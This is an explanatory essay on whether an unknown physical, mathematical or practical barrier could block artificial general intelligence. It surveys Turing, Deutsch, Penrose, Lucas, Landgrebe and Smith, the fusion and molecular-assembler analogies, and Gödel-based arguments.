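# Could an unknown physical or computational barrier prevent artificial general intelligence?

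## What does it mean to say that an unknown barrier will stop AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Several companies are trying to build one. Some people doubt that anyone ever will, and part of that doubt doesn't rest on a specific argument. These doubters expect something to get in the way but can't yet say what. It might be a law of physics, a mathematical limit, or an engineering problem that nobody manages to solve. This view has no established name. An unknown barrier, then, is an obstacle to AGI that some people suppose exists but that nobody has identified or demonstrated.

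An unknown barrier will stop AGI only if it blocks every route to it, including routes nobody has tried. The possible routes depend on what counts as a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) at first wanted to allow every engineering technique. He gave that up because someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be a feat of biology but hardly the construction of a thinking machine. He then limited the term to digital computers. A barrier that stopped digital computers could still allow AGI on some other artificial device.

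### Neighbouring claims

To say that an unknown barrier will stop AGI is to say that further research will at some point stop bringing it closer. This is easy to confuse with the claim that AGI is far off. Someone who expects AGI in the year 2400 need not believe in any barrier, because they may simply think that the work will take a long time and that every decade of research brings AGI closer.

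The claim that an unknown barrier will stop AGI is also different from the claim that present methods will not produce it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites scholarship holding that good scores on narrow tests are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence. The paper also argues that general intelligence depends on a set of properties, none of which reduces to the others, rather than on a single missing ingredient such as a body or a grasp of cause and effect. Even if all of this is right, a new method could still meet the requirements. A critic can believe that today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to AGI and still be quite confident that something else will.

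Consciousness is a separate matter, because AGI is defined by what a machine can do, regardless of whether it feels anything while doing it. In a 1949 lecture, Professor Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing, responding to the lecture, granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before asking whether a machine could hold a conversation. It is still unsolved. *AI and Consciousness*, a book-length survey of the question, begins under the heading "Experts Do Not Know and You Do Not Know". Even a proof that no machine could ever be conscious would not rule out AGI in the sense of a machine that does the work.

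### Turing machines, computability and intractability

Several candidate barriers concern what computers can calculate, and they rest on a few ideas from the theory of computation.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human clerk who must follow a book of rules exactly and never runs out of paper. A Turing machine replaces the paper with an endless strip of squares and the clerk with a device that reads one square at a time. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a row of strokes starts at the leftmost stroke. If a square has a stroke, the machine moves one square to the right; if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Given three strokes, it passes over them, writes a fourth and stops. With more elaborate rules, Turing machines can do anything an ordinary computer can do. Some are universal, which means they can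 mimic any other Turing machine once they have its rules. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite memory, so it can't do anything that is impossible for every Turing machine.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves every instance of it in a finite number of steps. Deciding whether a whole number is prime is computable, because you can divide it by 2, 3, and so on, and check whether any smaller number goes in exactly. For 91, the search ends at 7. Some well-defined problems are not computable, and the standard example is the halting problem. As *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that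 runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The prediction would be wrong, so no perfect checker can exist. This alone is not a barrier to AGI, because AGI only has to match people, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem.

An intractable problem is computable, but the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that no real machine can solve large cases. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a number of towns, and a computer checks every possible trip. Ten towns allow 181,440 different round trips. Twenty allow about 61 quadrillion, and a computer checking a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. With thirty towns, the same computer would need about 140 trillion years.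 Better methods are far faster, but computer scientists know of none that avoids explosive growth in running time on every possible map. Delivery firms can still plan their routes because they only need a good route, which is much easier to find than the best one.

### In principle or in practice, named or unnamed

A barrier in principle comes from physical law or mathematics, and no engineering could remove it. Digital computers would face such a barrier if human thought relied on solving an uncomputable problem. A barrier in practice comes from limits on cost, time, materials or know-how, and may last ten years or forever. Intractability falls between the two. Mathematics determines how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, but whether that growth matters depends on how large the problem is and whether an approximate answer is good enough.

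Some people today hold the stronger view, that AGI is impossible in principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. It rejects the reply that brains are physical systems, physical systems are computable, and so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Someone who holds the weaker view can accept the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and still expect every attempt to build an artificial one to run out of money or ideas.

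Some sceptics name a specific barrier. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* that AI could never work because human brains exploit exotic physics that no program can capture. In the blog post *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls this claim incorrect "in my view and in most experts'". He adds that AIs now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in the self-reference that Penrose thought was beyond any program. Another proposed barrier is mathematical, and rests on a published claim to have proved that learning AGI from data is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) argues that the claimed proof has a specific flaw, but concedes that nobody has proved the opposite.

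In both of those disputes, critics can look for a piece of physics or check a line in a proof. An unnamed barrier gives them much less to examine. Refuting Penrose or finding a gap in a theorem does not refute it, because its defender can always say that the true obstacle lies elsewhere. Working AGI would refute it, but short of that the only evidence is indirect, such as how often vague expectations of this kind have come true before. The view is also hard to support, since a person who cannot say what the obstacle is cannot say why nobody will get round it.

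### Turing and telepathy

The idea that people might have some unexplained power that machines lack is as old as the modern debate. Turing's 1950 paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered nine objections, the last of which was the argument from extrasensory perception. He called it "quite a strong one" and wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". He thought that if telepathy was real, one of the first ideas we would have to abandon was that human bodies move according to the known laws of physics, or to undiscovered laws much like them.

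Turing worked out how telepathy could spoil the imitation game. The interrogator holds a playing card and asks for its suit. A man who is a good telepathic receiver gives 130 right answers out of 400, while the computer can only guess and gets perhaps 104, so the interrogator can tell them apart. Blind guessing averages 100 right answers, and luck alone would produce 130 or more less than once in a thousand runs. Turing added that if the computer chose its answers with a random number generator, the interrogator's psychokinetic powers might act on the generator and improve the computer's score.

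One reply was that many scientific theories still work despite conflicting with telepathy. Turing found little comfort in this, because telepathy might matter especially for thinking. He proposed putting the contestants in a "telepathy-proof room". This would keep the game fair, but if people really were telepathic, a machine that won inside the room would still lack an ability that they had outside it. The objection is weaker now because mainstream science does not accept the evidence for telepathy that impressed Turing.

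Another of the nine objections, which Turing called "heads in the sand", is closer to the claim that an unnamed barrier will stop AGI. The objection is that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing remarked that people seldom put it so openly but that it affects most of those who think about the subject, perhaps intellectuals more than others, because they value thinking so highly. He did not try to refute it because he thought consolation would be more appropriate.

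### Russell on denial among researchers

Nearly seventy years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described something similar among AI researchers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that machines more capable than people could be catastrophic if they pursue badly chosen objectives, and complains that many researchers answer this worry by denying that their own field will succeed. He compares them to a bus driver with all of humanity on board, who admits that he is driving towards a cliff as hard as he can but asks the passengers to trust that the fuel will run out first.

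Russell's main example is a report from AI100, a long-running study of the future of AI, which stated that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from the book, he wrote that this was the first time to his knowledge that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report, and guessed that the motive was a tribal urge to defend the field against critics. He deals separately with the milder reply that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, another researcher, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on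 Mars.

Russell probably reads too much into the AI100 sentence, which concerns superhuman robots. A ceiling just above human ability would leave AGI possible. His bus analogy is a better argument for prudence than against the existence of a barrier. Counting on an obstacle is reckless when so much is at stake, even if the obstacle turns out to be real. Russell did not claim to know that there was none. In the same book he declined to say that success in AI was certain, and thought it quite unlikely within the next few years. He challenges the sceptics more directly by asking what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. That question has real force against a barrier in principle, but much less against someone who only expects the money or materials to run out.

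### Scientists who expected intelligence to prove too complex

Other doubters have pointed to complexity, which only partly identifies the obstacle. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the neuroscientist and Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman argued that believers in the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, vastly underestimate the brain. He said that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience, so the same input never produces the same set of signals twice. He called the singularity "a very unlikely idea". His point is mainly an argument against copying a particular brain, which AGI does not require. Edelman died in 2014, before the first large language models, so he left no view on them.

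The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from parts that have none. In 2008 he said that human-level AI might happen someday, but that "life and intelligence are far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe", and he doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. He also had a stake in the answer. *Hofstadter on AI* reproduces an interview in which he said that quick success would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep".

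By the summer of 2023, Hofstadter had changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes an interview in which he described his core beliefs as collapsing. He had never seen a reason why computers could not rival people in principle, so he had never believed in a barrier of that kind. His doubt was a feeling that came from the computers he knew around 1960, which were so rigid that one typing error ruined a program. Making such machines fluid seemed a task for hundreds of years. Turing had explained this sort of doubt in 1950. People see a great many machines, all of them limited, and conclude that all machines must have the same limits. Hofstadter gave up his doubt as programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages and wrote poetry. It now seemed to him that the mind might not be as "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined.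 Part of him expected machines to eclipse people within five years, and part of him within twenty.

Hofstadter still has some doubts. *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, an essay Norton wrote with AI help, quotes at length from a paper that Hofstadter published in May 2026. The paper discusses one model's answer to the puzzle of how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. The answer was sensible until the model added that the upright nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling off. Hofstadter writes that such blunders revive his doubt "as to whether LLMs possess concepts at all", and that this doubt is a huge relief. Yet he concedes, to his dismay, that today's models do something rather like passing Turing's test much of the time, and he suspects that a machine with a genuine "I" may arrive "perhaps even by 2033". He is more critical of claims that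 one already exists. *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, by Marcus, includes a letter in which Hofstadter gently turns away a reader who believed they had seen signs of consciousness in an LLM.

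## Does the human brain show that no such barrier exists?

The usual reply to anyone who expects an unknown barrier is that the human brain already does what the barrier is supposed to prevent. The brain is an existence proof, an actual example showing that something is possible. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical object.
2. Human brains are generally intelligent.
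3. So the laws of physics allow a physical object to be generally intelligent.
4. So a machine could be generally intelligent.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because whatever exists must be possible. Someone could reject step 1 by saying that an immaterial soul does the thinking, but even people who firmly deny that AGI is possible often accept that step. For example, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, yet describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

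The argument depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from step 3 alone. Step 4 adds the claims that general intelligence does not depend on living tissue, so a device made of other materials could have it, and that people could build such a device. The fact that parents produce new brains without knowing how brains work supports neither claim. The British physicist David Deutsch has tried to support both with a principle about what computers can simulate and an account of what physical law permits.

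### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) extended this idea to nature, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, which includes at least every object on which someone could do an experiment. By a perfect simulation he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the original. This conjecture is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. If it is true, some program would make a computer respond exactly as a brain does, and since AGI is defined by what a machine can do, step 4 would follow for computers.

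Deutsch did not prove that nature obeys the principle. He pointed out that a Turing machine fails the strict version even in classical physics. A pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, which contains more angles than a Turing machine has possible inputs, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. He then described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite number of distinguishable states. He wrote that whether it could do this for every finite system in the universe "must remain open" until physicists know more.

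His evidence that they might be came from the theory of black holes. If that theory is right, a region enclosed by a surface of area *A* has at most

*N* = exp(*Ac*³ / 4*ħG*)

distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *G* is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, large enough to hold a human brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. The number is finite, which is all the principle needs, but it is far too large to be any help to an engineer.

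Deutsch later went further in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, writing that AGI "must be possible" because computers can in principle emulate everything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. A passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. His 1985 paper supports only the narrower claim that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. A blog commentary on the essay, Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), also questions what exactly he proved and suggests that he could simply have pointed to the brain.

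Thirty years after the paper, Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, reported that nobody had yet deduced the principle from the laws of physics. He thought it would probably have to allow approximate simulation. He also turned to quantum computers, because ordinary computers are often hopelessly slow at simulating quantum processes, though he noted that quantum computers change how fast a simulation runs and not what can be simulated in principle. Physicists had shown how to simulate some simple relatives of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, but not the full theory. Gravity was harder, because nobody had worked out systematically how to simulate general relativity, and without a quantum theory of gravity it was unclear whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole.

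These gaps matter less for the brain than for the universe as a whole. The brain works through chemistry in warm, wet tissue, and nothing known about it involves an evaporating black hole, so the principle could fail for black holes and still hold for the brain. To find a barrier here, a sceptic has to argue, as Penrose did, that the brain relies on physics that no computer can reproduce.

### Deutsch on what physical law permits

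Even if a computer could in principle do what a brain does, people might be unable to make one do it. Deutsch (2012) addresses this in *Constructor Theory*, using a proposed theory that describes physics in terms of which changes can be brought about and which are impossible. He argues that if people fail at a task only because they lack knowledge or wealth, the task is still possible. If an obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, then the statement that it must remain would itself be a law of nature. On this argument, if no law of nature forbids a task, no such obstacle can exist.

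In a passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes, he likewise writes that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable given the right knowledge".

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a barrier in principle. If Deutsch is right, such a barrier would have to be a law of nature, perhaps an undiscovered one. It would have to permit brains that grow but forbid every manufactured device that does the same work, although the atoms in both obey the same physics. Deutsch also considers things that could persist if they existed but could not be made from the resources nature provides. Brains are not among them, since evolution produced them on Earth from ordinary chemicals.

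Deutsch's argument is much weaker against a barrier in practice. He calls a shortage of knowledge or wealth "parochial" and accepts that people may never do something that is possible. His division between possible and forbidden tasks also applies to tasks with a fixed budget and deadline, and changing the budget can change whether a task is possible. In one of his examples, nobody can turn a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold with less than (*M* − *m*)*c*² of added energy, because that energy has to supply the extra mass. With enough energy, the task is possible. Similarly, physics could allow AGI but rule it out below a certain amount of energy, and we can't work out that amount from Deutsch's argument.

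Whether people can get the right knowledge at all is a separate question. In an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch is reported as saying that only the laws of physics put an insuperable obstacle in the way of creating knowledge. The existence of brains doesn't support this further claim, because evolution made them without understanding anything. Deutsch also didn't think the knowledge was close. His Aeon essay said that work on AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades, and that AGI was neither impossible nor imminent. Even at the time, the LessWrong post disputed the claim that there had been no progress.

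### AI Impacts on possible and feasible

AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, makes a more cautious version of the argument but draws a stronger conclusion, that superhuman AI is very likely at some point. Superhuman AI here means AI that matches people at virtually every task and substantially beats them at some.

AI Impacts first points out a flaw in step 2, which is that no single brain can do every job as well as the best person at that job. Perhaps a brain only has room for one career, in which case a machine able to do any career would need far more storage and might cost far more. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example, and counts the cost of a task as the labour of the one person who does it. The same reasoning applies to AGI, because if one machine could not hold every skill, a collection of specialised machines could still do the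 work of a collection of specialised people.

AI Impacts then separates what can exist from what people can make on purpose. The water in Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, so that arrangement is possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it. They have no way to work out from the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" where all the water was. Even if they had a fairly detailed description, small errors would grow until the copy looked nothing like the original. AI Impacts says these difficulties don't seem to apply to superhuman AI, and concludes that being possible "strongly suggests" being feasible.

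It says little about why they don't apply, but the waterfall example suggests a good reason. Someone who wants a waterfall, but not that exact one at that exact moment, can make one with a pump and a ledge. The target for AGI is similarly broad, since it includes at least the billions of different brains that are generally intelligent.

The comparison is limited because people know much less about what makes something intelligent than about what makes something a waterfall. AI Impacts partly makes up for this by pointing out that AI systems already recognise images and write human-like language. It argues that it would be somewhat surprising if matching people at these tasks required methods so different that nobody could find them. The evidence has grown since 2022, and Aaronson's judgement that AIs now beat most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks goes well beyond those examples.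 AI Impacts adds that there will be a lot of money in replacing human labour, though it is less sure of this step because social or legal penalties could cancel the incentive.

### Does AGI need a copied brain?

*Why machines will still not rule the world* attacks the version of the argument that uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle to conclude that a quantum computer could simulate a brain. Quantum mechanics describes how an isolated system changes over a time *t* with the formula

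*U*(*t*) = exp(−*iHt*/*ħ*).

Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energies and interactions, and *U*(*t*) turns the starting state into the state at time *t*. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections.

They first object that the principle is a conjecture and that modern physics gives only very incomplete models of nature. Deutsch's own paper and Nielsen's column confirm that it is a conjecture. But the principle only has to hold for brains, or for something else that can do the same work. If it failed even for brains, that would rule out only the route through computers. Brains would still be physical and intelligent, so some other artificial device might use whatever physics they use.

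Their next objection is that the formula is useless without *H* and the starting state, which nobody can obtain for a brain. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Storing a single byte about each particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives. A full quantum description is far larger, because the particles' states can be linked and so can't be listed one by one. For just 300 particles with two states each, a general description takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A quantum computer would not need to write all these numbers down, but someone would still have to prepare it in the right starting state. This is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle.

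AGI does not require such a copy. It has to do the work people do, and no particular arrangement of particles seems essential even to human thought. The brain constantly replaces its atoms, yet a person who has learned long division can still do it. No two brains are identical, yet most can learn a language and a trade. Nobody has to specify 10²⁶ particles to make a brain, either. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into about 750 megabytes. A living cell must read the genome, and the resulting child needs years of experience, but human development shows that a generally intelligent system can form without anyone setting its exact starting state.

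Physicists often ignore individual particles, as when they predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature. Deutsch uses the term emergence for cases like this, in which the behaviour of many particles becomes simple when described at a higher level. He thinks it happens in only a tiny minority of complicated processes, so nobody can assume that thinking is one of them. Landgrebe and Smith believe that it isn't, for reasons that concern complex systems in general. They also argue that human intelligence needs the whole system working, since intoxication and neurological disease impair it. This shows that people depend on their brains working properly, but it does not show that every intelligent system needs the same parts, since electric motors work without the pistons that a petrol engine needs.

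Their last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a model that predicts an open, changing world, because it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic process. In such a process, the average over time along one history can differ from the average over many parallel histories.

This objection would also rule out intelligence in people, because a living person is only one history. Nobody has a complete predictive model of the world, yet people cope with situations they have never met. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation, connected to cameras and a voice, would respond as its original would, so it could handle new situations if the original could.

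Landgrebe and Smith also grant that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, which they say is compatible with their claim that the relevant models are unobtainable "in-practice". They think the limits of mathematics will keep those models permanently out of reach. But their case against AGI then depends on whether anyone can obtain a good enough model by some route, including training on data, and the objections to copying a brain don't settle that.

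### Fusion power

The Sun is an existence proof for nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists have been trying to generate power this way since the 1950s. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch used fusion to illustrate his view of what is possible. He wrote that a fusion reactor was beyond existing technology, but physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so it could "only be a matter of knowing how".

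The know-how has taken a long time to develop. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target containing a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. This was the first laboratory experiment in which fusion released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, far more than the fusion released. As of 2026, there is no commercial fusion power station.

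The Sun proved that fusion works in stars, but it was a poor guide to this difficulty because nobody can copy its method. Its gravity holds the fuel together, which takes the mass of a star. It also fuses its fuel very slowly. A cubic metre at the centre of the Sun produces a few hundred watts, about as much as a few old-fashioned light bulbs, and the Sun's total output is enormous only because the Sun is so large. A useful reactor has to produce far more power from each cubic metre. Most designs therefore use rarer forms of hydrogen that fuse more readily, and heat them to over 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the Sun's core.

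An unknown barrier to AGI could resemble the one facing fusion power, which physics allows but decades of effort have not produced cheaply enough to be worthwhile. The brain is a more encouraging example than the Sun in one respect, because it works at body temperature, uses about 20 watts and fits inside a skull. General intelligence therefore does not need extreme conditions or a huge machine, at least with the right design. Finding that design may be much harder, since evolution took several billion years to do it.

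### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Living cells contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, reads a strand of genetic material and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted that people would build much more versatile machines called molecular assemblers, which would build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely and making them react. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought that this was physically impossible. He wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001) that such robots would never arrive.

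According to excerpts that Finney (2001) copied out for a mailing list, Smalley had two main objections, both of which he considered fundamental. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an assembler adding an atom to a structure must also control the nearby atoms, because every bond depends on its neighbours. This would take many tiny fingers, but the fingers would themselves consist of atoms, and too few of them would fit into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom would often cling to the finger holding it, so the assembler could not release it in the right place.

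*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which the two men debated the question. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. He argued that fingers could not be necessary, because enzymes and ribosomes already did precise chemistry without them. This existence proof was a good answer to the 2001 article.

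Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, he wrote, and life has never used them to make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler's assembler would have the same limits if it used them, and otherwise it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated the point about water, since chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. But he was right that the existence of cells is evidence only that the kinds of things cells do are possible.

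Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes and no living cells. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He claimed that, with suitable molecules, this could perform millions of steps a second as reliably as the switches in a computer. He expected to build simple molecular machines in liquid first, then use them to build better ones. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he suspected that very few reactions would work reliably. He still held that real control required something much like an enzyme, and therefore a liquid.

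The ribosome showed that molecular machines were possible, but it could no longer settle the debate because Drexler was now defending machines that worked on different principles and made different products. His evidence for those machines was mostly calculation. Smalley gave reasons to expect the chemistry to be difficult, but he identified no law that forbade it. He also treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That was a mistake, because a method could exist even if Drexler had not yet found it.

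Experiments have not settled the question. Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* describes how researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle fine enough to move single molecules, to make two molecules of iodobenzene react to form biphenyl. This shows that mechanical positioning can produce a chosen reaction, though making one molecule this way is far from running a factory. In June 2004 Drexler challenged his critics again, in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. He said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse the argument that controlled synthesis needs water. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. Smalley died in 2005, and since then nobody has built a general-purpose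 assembler or shown that one is impossible.

AGI also requires moving from living material to something else, so a sceptic can reasonably say that brains prove too little, just as ribosomes did. But AGI is a less ambitious goal than Drexler's, because it only has to do work that people already do, while his assemblers were supposed to make things that no cell makes. AGI research has also got much further. Non-living machines already hold conversations, translate and write programs, which would have counted as signs of intelligence in any earlier decade. Any unknown barrier would have to lie between these abilities and the rest of what people can do. The brain makes it hard to believe that a law of nature imposes such a barrier, but it gives no estimate of the resources needed for the remaining work.

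## Could the brain rely on physics that computers cannot reproduce?

The brain would be a poor guide to what computers can do if thinking depended on a physical process that no computer could simulate. The confirmed laws of physics contain no such process, but Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that an undiscovered law does. He uses a theorem of logic to argue that human understanding is not computable, then suggests where in physics and the brain the non-computable step might happen.

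### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

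Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write a statement G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, that proof would make G false, and the system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Gödel also showed, in his second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

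Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which extends Turing's proof about the halting problem. All the programs that take a whole number as input can be numbered, and *C*ₖ(*n*) stands for program *k* running on the number *n*. Suppose a procedure *A* detects programs that never stop, and is sound, meaning it is never wrong: it halts on the pair (*q*, *n*) only if *C*_q(*n*) runs forever. Running *A* on (*n*, *n*) needs only one input, so it is itself a program on the list, say number *k*. When *n* is *k*, running *A* on (*k*, *k*) is therefore the same computation as *C*ₖ(*k*). If that computation halted, the soundness of *A* would imply that it runs forever, which is a contradiction. So it runs forever. Anyone who knows that *A* is sound can therefore know that *C*ₖ(*k*) never stops, although *A* cannot detect this.

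### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows fixed rules from fixed starting information, so a formal system can represent everything it is able to assert.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel statement that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
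4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer might add the missing statement to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have its own Gödel statement. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements must follow some finite rule to do so, and Gödel's method then applies to the enlarged system. Lucas thought that a machine could simulate any given piece of mental behaviour, but that no single machine could simulate all of it.

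This claim is narrower than it first seems. Turing had already replied that a person who finds a question one machine cannot answer has not beaten all machines at once, and Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He called the questions machines cannot answer niggling and even trivial, and accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all other respects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that a sound argument would rule out a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. But AGI only has to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, and very little of that work involves recognising Gödel statements. Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might have a mind of its own, although he would no longer have called it a machine.

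Penrose needs a stronger conclusion to show that there is a barrier to AGI. He holds that people see the truth of a Gödel statement with the same understanding they use everywhere else, and that no computer can have it.

### Can people know that their own reasoning is consistent?

Most critics of the argument attack step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the Gödel statement itself is true, a person must know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to capture that person's own reasoning, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent.

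Lucas saw the difficulty and argued that people may reasonably claim to know they are consistent. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, but people won't assert just anything, and they drop a contradiction when they notice it. So he regarded human inconsistencies as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunction. But correcting the contradictions we notice doesn't show that none remain. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think. That assumption could still be false, even if we can't do without it. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until it turned out to contain a contradiction.

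The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind*, accepted the weaker conclusion that no program we can *know* to be sound can reproduce all of our mathematical ability. But one whose soundness we cannot know might still do it. Putnam imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book, which people could write down and run but not understand well enough to tell whether it would produce only correct mathematics. If the program was sound, its Gödel statement would be true, but nobody could see that it was true.

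Penrose argued that mathematicians could not be relying on rules whose soundness they could not see. That is plausible for a short rule of inference, but Putnam and Chalmers both replied that a program simulating a brain need not consist of short rules. Translating such a program into a formal system would only produce rules as hard to understand as the program itself.

In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) wrote that even if a robot's mind were unfathomable, its makers would know the learning procedures that produced it, and could in principle work out the corresponding formal system from those. This doesn't help much, because specifying a system is much easier than knowing that it is sound. Developers of large language models, for example, know the training procedure and have every number in the finished model, but they can't tell from either whether the model will ever assert a false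 theorem.

Penrose also doubted that evolution could have produced a suitable program. The program would have to handle mathematical questions that the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of modern mathematics, cannot settle, and answering such questions did not help our ancestors survive. He thought evolution had instead favoured a general capacity for understanding. This is reasonable, but a general capacity could be computational, and people also have abilities that evolution did not select for, such as playing chess and writing software.

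Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their actual output is inconsistent. Penrose answered that they can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerned what they could see in principle. Putnam replied that a realistic simulation would then have to be able to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. It applies to a system whose theorems a computer can list one by one. When a program can withdraw earlier claims, there may be no way for any computer to list the claims it never withdraws. Lucas had insisted that Gödel's result still applied to a self-correcting machine, but Putnam's mathematical argument is stronger.

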